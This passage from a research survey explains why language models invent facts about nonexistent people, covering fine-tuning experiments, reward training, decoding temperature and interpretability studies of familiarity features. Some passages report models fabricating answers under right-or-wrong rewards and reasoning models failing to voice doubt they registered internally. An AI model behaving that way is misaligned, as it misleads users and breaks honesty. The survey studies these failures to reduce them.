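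Even when a language model can search the web, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards it for making something up if the search finds nothing.

The theory's biggest gap for invented people is that the singleton theorem assumes every question has a right answer. A question about a real person's birthday has one, even if the training text doesn't mention it. But General Fenwright never existed, so he has no birthday, and the only valid reply is to say so. The more general theorem about judging can handle such questions in principle, but it assumes that they are as common in the training examples as they are among users' questions. People seldom write about when a nonexistent person died, so the theory largely doesn't cover a question about Fenwright.

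Missing facts also can't explain why the wording of a question matters so much. In PhantomBench, GPT-OSS 20B seldom confirmed that an invented thing existed but usually gave a location when asked where it was, although it lacked the same information both times. This may be partly because the model is calibrated to how people usually answer each question, but the theory doesn't require post-trained models like GPT-OSS to be calibrated.

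## Experiments that change the training or the decoding

To find out what causes a kind of error, researchers have to change one thing about a model, keep the rest the same and see whether the errors change. They have done this with the text a model learns from, the rewards it receives in post-training and the routine that picks its tokens. They mostly use small models, because few groups can afford to train a large one several times.

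### When a model starts inventing people

It is hard to know exactly what ordinary training text contains about a person. Several groups have avoided this problem by training models on biographies of invented people. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes 100,000 such people, with birthplaces, universities and employers picked at random by a program. One is Anya Briar Forger, who grew up in Princeton and worked in Menlo Park. Because the facts follow no pattern, a model that reliably gets them right must have learned them from her biography.

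Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a language model from scratch on biographies of this kind. The model had 44 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a commercial chatbot has. Each invented person had six facts, such as a date of birth, a university and an employer. A program wrote many versions of each biography from different sentence templates, and the researchers tested the model on wordings it had not seen, so it could not succeed just by memorising sentences.

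The model learned in three stages. It first learned which answers were common, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Then it got stuck for a while, making the same predictions for everybody. The length of this stage grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training text. Finally, the model began to connect particular names with facts.

The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in the training text. During the wait, it spread its probability over all the possible answers for these strangers, as it did for everyone else, which is the best any model could do without information. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in the training text, it also began to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers about the strangers.

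Zucchet and colleagues call this overconfidence "hallucination". That is a slightly unusual use of the word, because a model in the waiting stage would name a wrong birthplace about as often if it had to name one. After that stage, the model loses the even spread of probabilities that could have shown it was guessing. Some of the signal survives, since the model remained less confident about people it had not read about than about those it had.

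This goes beyond the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which even a calibrated model invents birthdays. The small model started out calibrated but became miscalibrated about exactly the people it had no information about. Nothing in its training discouraged this, presumably because every biography in the training data gave an answer. It is much less certain that a large model trained on ordinary text goes through the same stages, although they did reappear when the researchers changed the model's size and parts of its design.

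### Teaching a finished model new facts

Developers often continue training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it is the usual first step of post-training. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a new group of invented people, it lost much of what it knew about the old group within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new one. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. Fine-tuning on people the model already knew did not cause this loss.

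The best-known experiment on this question is a little older and used a much larger model, Google's PaLM 2-S. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested what many researchers had suspected, that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to state things for which it has no basis. The test used simple questions drawn from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company.

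They first tested what the model knew by putting each question to it in ten different prompts. They collected 17 answers per prompt, one made of the most likely tokens and 16 drawn at random. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened with 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

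The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so the damage depended on how long training lasted. When the researchers stopped at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the examples, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned all of them, they did a lot of harm. The table compares two of the sets.

| Fine-tuning examples | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, stopped early | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
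|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last two columns cover facts that the model always got right before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through unknown facts, it got nearly half of these known facts wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in a formula, estimated from all their training runs:

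test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

So learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The formula is approximate. For a completely learned set of half known and half unknown facts, it gives 36.4%, while the measured accuracy was 38.8%. A similar formula with smaller effects held for kinds of question that were missing from the fine-tuning examples, so teaching a model where places are can make its answers about who founded what less accurate.

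### What later experiments corrected

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and got much the same result. Accuracy on facts the models already knew rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as they learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained no new facts.

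The researchers also revised their explanation in the new study. In 2024 they thought the model was probably picking up a habit of answering without a basis. If so, the subject of the new facts should hardly matter. In 2026 they taught a model which countries up to a million made-up places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

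Teaching a model a million new places with name-like labels lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with random labels lowered it by no more than 4. Accuracy fell more when the labels looked more like real names. With 10,000 new places, the drop was 2.1 points for random labels, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of partly scrambled name, and 10.3 for name-like labels. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar way. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may also place Milan in Greece.

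This is strong evidence against the idea that the model runs out of capacity, since the random labels also took up capacity. It is weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because such a habit could also spread more easily between questions that look alike and produce the same ranking.

Overwriting does suggest a remedy, though. Kaplan and colleagues kept a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised the model when its probabilities drifted from the copy's. The model then learned the new facts almost as well, and the loss of old ones shrank from 15 points to 2. In fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, which contain facts only incidentally, the same method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

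The damage from fine-tuning on unknown facts also depends on how those facts are distributed. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with invented people, each given a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. A few unfamiliar death years did severe damage if the fine-tuning set included no familiar death years, but much less if it included some. The overall share of new facts, which Gekhman and colleagues had varied, therefore matters less than whether a whole type of fact is new. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

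The studies disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. Dang and colleagues found that the model relies less on the person's name when it answers. Zucchet and colleagues looked for such a change, found hardly any, and reproduced the forgetting in a toy network that had no such mechanism. The models differ greatly in size and training, so both groups may be right about the models they studied.

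### What fine-tuning has to do with invented people

Almost all of these measurements concern facts that the model used to get right. A model that places Milan in Greece is hallucinating about a real city, not inventing one. The experiments are much less informative about why a chatbot gives General Fenwright a date of death, because the chatbot never had a correct answer.

In a 2024 experiment cited by Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues gave fine-tuned models questions that the models could not answer. The replies imitated how the fine-tuning examples had handled unknown facts. If those examples stated such facts confidently, the models confidently stated made-up ones.

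Fine-tuning examples can also teach a model to say that it doesn't know. In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That is 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the actual answers. The change removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about a sixth of the right ones.

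According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models already knew. That fits the low hallucination rate of Llama 3.1 8B on invented names, but Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated much more often on the same names, so other factors must also matter.

### Training models to reason

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that these models identify unanswerable questions less often than other models do, although one might expect the opposite.

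The researchers combined 20 sets of questions, which included more than 35,000 questions that no model can properly answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

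To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chatbots they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on mathematics problems, the main subject of their reasoning training. The models often made up the missing information and then calculated a precise answer from it.

This comparison covers only two pairs of models, and each reasoning model may differ from its partner in other ways. The Tülu 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers published a copy after every stage of post-training. Training on example answers, and then on human preferences between answers, mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing details. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse.

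Longer reasoning did not help either. When the researchers let the model s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more answerable problems but abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results with OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

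Not all of these failures are hallucinations. A model can fail one of the tests by giving a firm opinion on a matter of taste, without inventing anything. The made-up details in the mathematics problems are more relevant, as are the high rates at which reasoning models accepted invented names in PhantomBench.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The reasoning versions again had more trouble with unanswerable questions, relative to answerable ones, than the ordinary versions did. They wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, although they typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The 83 people in the analysis spent about the same time on both kinds of question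 and abstained more accurately than any of the reasoning models.

The researchers then trained four reasoning models with a different reward, which favoured correct answers and correct abstentions and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models still answered ordinary questions well. So reasoning itself isn't the problem. But the gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions, because the training and test questions came from the same two collections, and 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, far more than a chatbot normally gets.

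*KARL* (2026) shows the effect of the reward more directly. Training on 19,200 factual questions with a reward that only distinguished right from wrong made models completely stop abstaining. A three-valued reward that also took account of abstention restored abstention but lowered accuracy. This is close to the experiment that Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing lacked, although it changes the training reward, not the public tests they blame.

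The damage can also spread to tasks outside the training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026) on models that can call outside programs, known as tools. After reward training on school mathematics alone, the models more often made up a tool when the right one was missing. Prompts telling them not to make up tools hardly helped.

### How temperature changes the odds

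Once training is over, a model assigns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, apart from small technical variations. The rest is up to decoding. Its main setting is the temperature, T, which turns each token's probability p into a new one:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

Programmers usually write this with the model's raw scores, z, as exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, which gives the same result. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and higher ones even out the differences. The formula doesn't work at 0, so the software takes the most likely token every time.

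Suppose a chatbot has written "The general was born in" and is choosing between four years, each a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the routine squares the probabilities to get 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, raises the most likely year's probability from 40% to about 53%.

| Birth year | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
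|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 53% | 40% | 35% |
| 1821 | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| 1822 | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| 1831 | 3% | 10% | 14% |

A lower temperature makes the chatbot more likely to be right if the general was born in 1820, but less likely if he was born in 1822, and at 0 it can never give 1822. General Fenwright never existed, so for him all four years are wrong. The chatbot invents a birth year for him at every temperature, and if it always takes the likeliest token, that year is always 1820.

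Once a model has written "The general was born in", it is very unlikely to continue with "I don't know". Whether it abstains depends more on how the reply begins, and a low temperature makes the more likely opening even more likely. Suppose a model would begin with an abstention 30% of the time and with a biography 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of biographies rises to 84%, and at 0 it reaches 100%. If the model would instead begin with an abstention 60% of the time, a temperature of 0 would make it always abstain, which would end the inventions.

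### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k at 2, only 1820 and 1821 remain, and their chances rise to 57% and 43%. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, that group is 1820, 1821 and 1822.

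The advantage of nucleus sampling is that the number of candidate tokens adapts to the context. It keeps only one token when that token has a probability of 95%, but it can keep hundreds when that many would fit. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced the method, argues that the low end of a model's probabilities is unreliable, but that always choosing the most likely text works badly for open-ended writing.

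Unlikely tokens matter because a long answer has many steps at which one could be sampled. If bad tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token reply will contain at least one 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200).

Nucleus sampling still allows the same amount of randomness everywhere, including in places where only one word can be true. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) found that this made text less factual and proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which becomes stricter in the course of each sentence:

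p at the t-th token of a sentence = the larger of ω and p × λ^(t − 1)

*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) set p and λ to 0.9 and ω to 0.7 in a later comparison. With these settings, p falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.7, where it stays until the next sentence begins. The reasoning is that a sentence can open in many ways, but its later words depend on what it is about. In the birth-year example, a p of 0.7 would leave only 1820 and 1821.

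The method made text more factual but less varied. It was designed before chatbots were common, for models that continued a text freely. It can't help with Fenwright, because both of the remaining years are false.

### Does temperature matter in practice?

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci give the clearest evidence that raising the temperature makes models less accurate. They tested five models, using 1,000 questions from each of three question sets. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly at a temperature of 0. They then asked every question ten times at each of ten temperatures up to 2. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and in some cases the smaller models' accuracy fell by more than 60%.

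But their sample left out questions that a model gets wrong at temperature 0 and sometimes right at 1, so accuracy could fall but not rise as the temperature increased. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 17% of the facts were ones that PaLM 2-S never got right when it chose the likeliest tokens but sometimes got right when it drew them at random. Asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, it gave answers such as film director and actor when it chose the likeliest tokens, and occasionally the correct one, journalist, when it drew them at random.

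When researchers keep all the questions, the effect nearly disappears at ordinary settings. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 questions to four recent models at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of questions with completely correct answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar stability between 0 and 1 for answers based on a supplied text. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose answers to one set of questions became less similar to the reference answers, with the similarity score falling from 0.60 to 0.47.

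These studies mostly measure right answers, but *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often models invent answers. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, gave 35 open models long sets of computer-generated documents. Some of his questions were about people, things and details that appeared nowhere in the documents, and he counted how often the models answered anyway at four temperatures from 0 to 1.

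Roig reports that a temperature above 0 gave the least fabrication in 53% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. The figure doesn't support this, because three of the four settings tested were above 0. If temperature made no difference, 0 would come out best about a quarter of the time by chance, and it did so 47% of the time. A low temperature seems to help some models and hurt others, which is what one would expect if it exaggerates each model's existing tendency to answer or abstain.

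Other factors made a much larger difference. With each model at its best temperature, the worst model fabricated answers to 78% of these questions and the best to 1%. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers 7% of the time when given 32,000 tokens of documents and 70% of the time when given 200,000.

With long documents, models were also much more likely to fall into endless repetition at a temperature of 0 than at 1, in the worst case 48 times as likely.

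### How one wrong word leads to a false story

However the routine picks a token, the model has to continue from it. Suppose someone asks whether 10,007 is prime, which it is, and the reply begins with "No". The most likely continuation is a reason, so the model may write that 10,007 equals 7 × 1,429. If someone separately asks whether that multiplication is correct, the same model might well reply that it isn't.

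*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then justified it with at least one false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore made most of the false claims because they had already given a wrong answer, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

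The researchers chose questions that provoke this behaviour, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Both models are also old. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect through associations between words. Once a reply has mentioned *The Lion King*, for instance, the name Elton John becomes more likely, whether or not it belongs in the answer.

An invented biography is a somewhat different case, because the chatbot has no true version to compare it with and so may not recognise General Fenwright's battle and widow as false later. Snowballing explains why the story grows and stays consistent, as when Gemini and ChatGPT added more detail after Sand asked for their sources, but it doesn't explain the first false statement.

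Models that reason before answering can try out an answer before committing to it, which should make them less prone to the problem and probably does help with prime numbers. But when reasoning models in AbstentionBench made up a missing detail, they went on to base a whole calculation on it, so the snowball can also start within the reasoning.

### What decoding cannot repair

Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions by how reliably PaLM 2-S answered them, which gives a rough idea of how much decoding could achieve. When the model used the most likely tokens, it got 24% of the facts right in every prompt, and a high temperature can only make those answers worse. For another 23%, the answer depended on the prompt, and the model got 17% right only when it sampled tokens at random. For these two groups, the choice of tokens can help or hurt. The model never got the remaining 36% right in 170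 attempts. No temperature is likely to help with those, and the only good reply is to abstain.

Questions about people who never existed all belong to the last group. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of hallucination in industrial uses, similarly does not treat lowering the temperature as a remedy, because it makes answers more repeatable without supplying the information the model lacks. Decoding can change whether a model abstains or invents an answer, but only if training has made both reasonably likely.

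The sizes of the effects also suggest that training matters more than temperature, although they come from different tests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the results of recent models by less than a point, while teaching PaLM 2-S to say "I don't know" removed more than half of its wrong answers. Very high temperatures do cause errors, especially in small models.

A low temperature can even make an invention harder to detect. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. At a temperature of 0, it would probably have given the same wrong date each time.

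## What happens inside a language model when it invents a person

One model leans towards inventing a life for General Fenwright, and another towards replying that it has no record of him. Decoding can't explain this difference, so researchers have looked at the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing the first token of its reply. Several groups have found a signal there that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. When they changed it, models declined to discuss a famous athlete or described one who doesn't exist.

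### Features and steering

A language model processes text in stages called layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for every token. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers, and each list contains 3,584 numbers. A number rarely means anything by itself, because it helps to represent many unrelated things. But some patterns across the list appear whenever the text concerns a particular thing, such as a sport or a first name. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

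To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

list of numbers ≈ constant + a₁ × pattern 1 + a₂ × pattern 2 + a₃ × pattern 3 + …

Each a is the strength of one feature at that point in the text. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the list accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. For Gemma 2 9B, *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder with a dictionary of 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They work out afterwards what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active, so a label like "first names" is their interpretation.

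A feature that is active whenever a model makes something up may still have no influence on the answer. To test for influence, researchers change the list while the model is running:

new list = old list + s × pattern

Researchers call this steering. A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. If steering changes the answer but adding random patterns of similar size doesn't, the feature probably helps cause the answer.

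### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, were the first to find such features for the familiarity of names. They asked the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs listed in Wikidata. If a model got at least two facts about something right, they counted it as known to that model. If it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown, and they discarded the cases in between. They then scored each feature:

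separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

The best-scoring features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

The Wikidata names belong to real things, so "unknown" here means that the model couldn't give facts about them. The feature may therefore not distinguish an obscure real general from an invented one, which would fit the PhantomBench results for rare things.

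For the steering tests, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It normally declined to answer some of them. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model so that no part of it could produce this feature, it declined many fewer questions than usual.

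Turning up the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly overall, but it got the model to answer in individual cases. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. With the feature turned up, the model made up facts about him.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added pattern was also about twice the size of the list it was added to. A change that large shows what the feature can do, but it is far from normal operation.

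Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention, which moves information from one token to another. When a name is familiar, certain parts of the model's later layers draw heavily on it to fetch facts for the answer. Turning up the unknown-name feature made those parts draw on the name less.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base models, but the same features also affected how often the chat models declined to answer. The familiarity signal apparently forms during pretraining, and post-training then links it to declining to answer.

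### The default "can't answer" circuit

A few months later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model, with 30 million features, and used it to trace which features influenced which others for a given question. They then tested the result by steering the original model. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a group of features that work together.

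One of their questions was about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. They had Haiku continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, and it wrote "Pickleball" and explained the game. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

In the chat, features related to sport made the name of a sport more likely, while features the researchers labelled "can't answer" made an apology more likely. The "can't answer" features were active mainly because the text was a conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default in any chat. "Unknown name" features made an apology even more likely, and they also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

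Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

The same circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it abstained. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. Steering supported this explanation:

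| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, even chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" turned up | Not enough to make it abstain |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" turned up | Makes up an answer |
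| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" turned down | Abstains once the change is large enough |

The third result surprised the researchers and differs from what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the other tests supported the circuit, but the researchers had to change the features by amounts that were large compared with their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

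The Karpathy case suggests that recognising a name can lead a model to answer even if it lacks the fact. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of four Polish models, shows that the gap between recognising names and knowing facts can be large. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, separated well-known from invented names almost perfectly in its internal numbers, but it answered correctly for none of 42 well-known athletes. The largest, with 11 billion, answered correctly for 19 of them.

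### What this suggests about an invented general

These experiments didn't trace any questions about invented historical figures, so applying them to General Fenwright is an inference. If other chatbots have a circuit like Haiku's, they should normally decline to say when he died, because his name activates no "known entity" features and the "can't answer" features stay on. A base model doesn't decline by default, so it would probably give a year.

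A real-sounding name doesn't seem to be enough to switch the default off. "Wilson Brown" consists of two common names, but Gemma 2 2B still abstained. "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature even though it is one letter away from a famous name. This agrees with PhantomBench, where the plausibility of an invented name correlated only weakly with hallucination.

Other words in the question may be more likely to cause an invented answer. In Haiku, the features that suppress abstention seem to respond to familiar topics as well as to familiar people. If someone asks how General Fenwright held his position at Gettysburg, the battle might activate "known answer" features even though the general doesn't. That would also fit Sand's question about the diary, which mentioned an obscure diarist and the better-known Saipan. Nobody outside Google can check whether this happened in Gemini.

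The fact requested may matter too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, start from the observation that a single calculation can answer some kinds of question fairly well:

numbers for the answer ≈ W × numbers for the subject + b

Each kind of question has its own fixed W and b. For the country of a landmark, the same W and b roughly convert any landmark's numbers into those for its country, so they can also produce a country for a landmark that doesn't exist. The formula works less well for the head of a company, and the model has to rely more on what it has learned about that company.

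The researchers measured how well the formula worked for 15 kinds of question about real things, then asked four models about 200 made-up subjects of each kind. The better the formula worked for a kind of question, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One model said the invented Tedoso Hall was in the United States. By this reasoning, a chatbot would be more likely to invent the country Fenwright served than the name of his father. This might also help explain why the wording of the question mattered so much in PhantomBench.

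However, a country may be easier to guess than a father because there are far fewer possible answers. Lu and colleagues partly controlled for this but couldn't rule it out, and they did not use steering to test the mechanism.

### Models that detect a fake name and describe it anyway

Later work disputes how closely the familiarity signal controls a model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could use the model's internal numbers to tell the two kinds of question apart perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

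The researchers then found a feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it to 50 times its normal strength did not make the model abstain more often. The pattern that best detected invented names was almost unrelated to the one that produced abstentions. As directions, the two were about 83 degrees apart, where 0 means identical and 90 means unrelated.

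In an earlier study, by contrast, Ferrando and colleagues got the same model to abstain nearly every time, possibly because they used different features. Their best features were in the middle layers and influenced how the model retrieved facts in layers such as 18 and 20. Galeone and colleagues' feature is in layer 22 of 26, so changing it may come too late to affect that retrieval.

Galeone and colleagues also tried 30 questions with less obvious inventions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The model abstained on only 13% of them, compared with 40% for names that sounded made up. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 5% to 30%, which is still low. Steering the model with a pattern that combined detection and abstention raised the abstention rate to 60%, but the model also wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. The perfect detection score was measured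 on names like Norlandia, so it may not apply to the treaties.

The best evidence from a newer model supports the original account. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models on real and invented Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Models from all four families represented real and invented names differently, but only Gemma 4 12B ever declined to answer, and Qwen3 14B answered every question, mostly incorrectly.

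Brzezinka then changed a single familiarity pattern in one layer of Gemma 4 12B. Shifting it in one direction raised the abstention rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it in the other lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to 0%. The effect on unknown names was much stronger than the one Ferrando and colleagues got by turning up their known-name feature.

So a model can have the signal without using it, and whether it uses it probably depends on post-training. In a small test by Galeone and colleagues, for example, Llama 3.2 1B abstained on every invented name, even though its detection and abstention patterns were nearly as unrelated as Gemma's.

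Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation between facts and the judgment of whether the model can answer. They scrambled the numbers that represent a name in Qwen 2.5 models, then restored them one layer at a time to see where the model's yes-or-no judgment recovered. It recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier research had located facts about a third of the way through. Fine-tuning on new facts can also create a mismatch between the facts a model holds and its judgment of whether it can answer. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, found signs that such fine-tuning disrupts access to facts the model already had.

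### Errors about familiar people

Inventions about unfamiliar people may be easier to detect from a model's internal activity than errors about familiar ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the person's name. If blocking it changed the output a lot, the error came from something the model associated with the person, as when it gave Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. If the output changed little, the model had hardly used the name, as when it guessed that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

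Detectors that read the model's internal numbers could usually tell guesses like the second from correct answers, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors based on associations, like the first, because the model produces these in much the same way as it recalls real facts. Training the model to abstain worked on 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the association errors. Karpathy's supposed paper looks like an association error, while a biography of Fenwright should be closer to a guess.

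*HalluSAE* also deals mainly with errors about real people and things. Chen and colleagues measured how far each answer's features were from the average for true answers. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap between false and true answers was close to zero up to layer 22, then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. They compare this to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. Some gap was to be expected, however, because they measured distance from the average true answer.

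Their detector, which uses 100 features, is more informative. It scored 0.93 on questions like those it was trained on and 0.80 on a different set. Some of the features correspond to specific mistakes. One was active when the model gave 1993 as the year regardless of the right answer, and another when the model confused pairs such as Tesla and Edison. Chen and colleagues call these features causes, but they selected them by calculating how strongly each favoured the wrong word, which is weaker evidence of causation than steering.

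### Are there hallucination neurons?

Some researchers have looked for the source of hallucinations in individual neurons, the small units that do much of the calculation within a layer. In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues reported that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether an answer was a hallucination. They selected the neurons using trivia questions, then tested them on questions about things that don't exist. The predictions were right 97% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 43% of the time for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing.

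Amplifying these neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, to give in to mistaken objections, and to comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result. That might be one reason models in PhantomBench accepted so many invented events.

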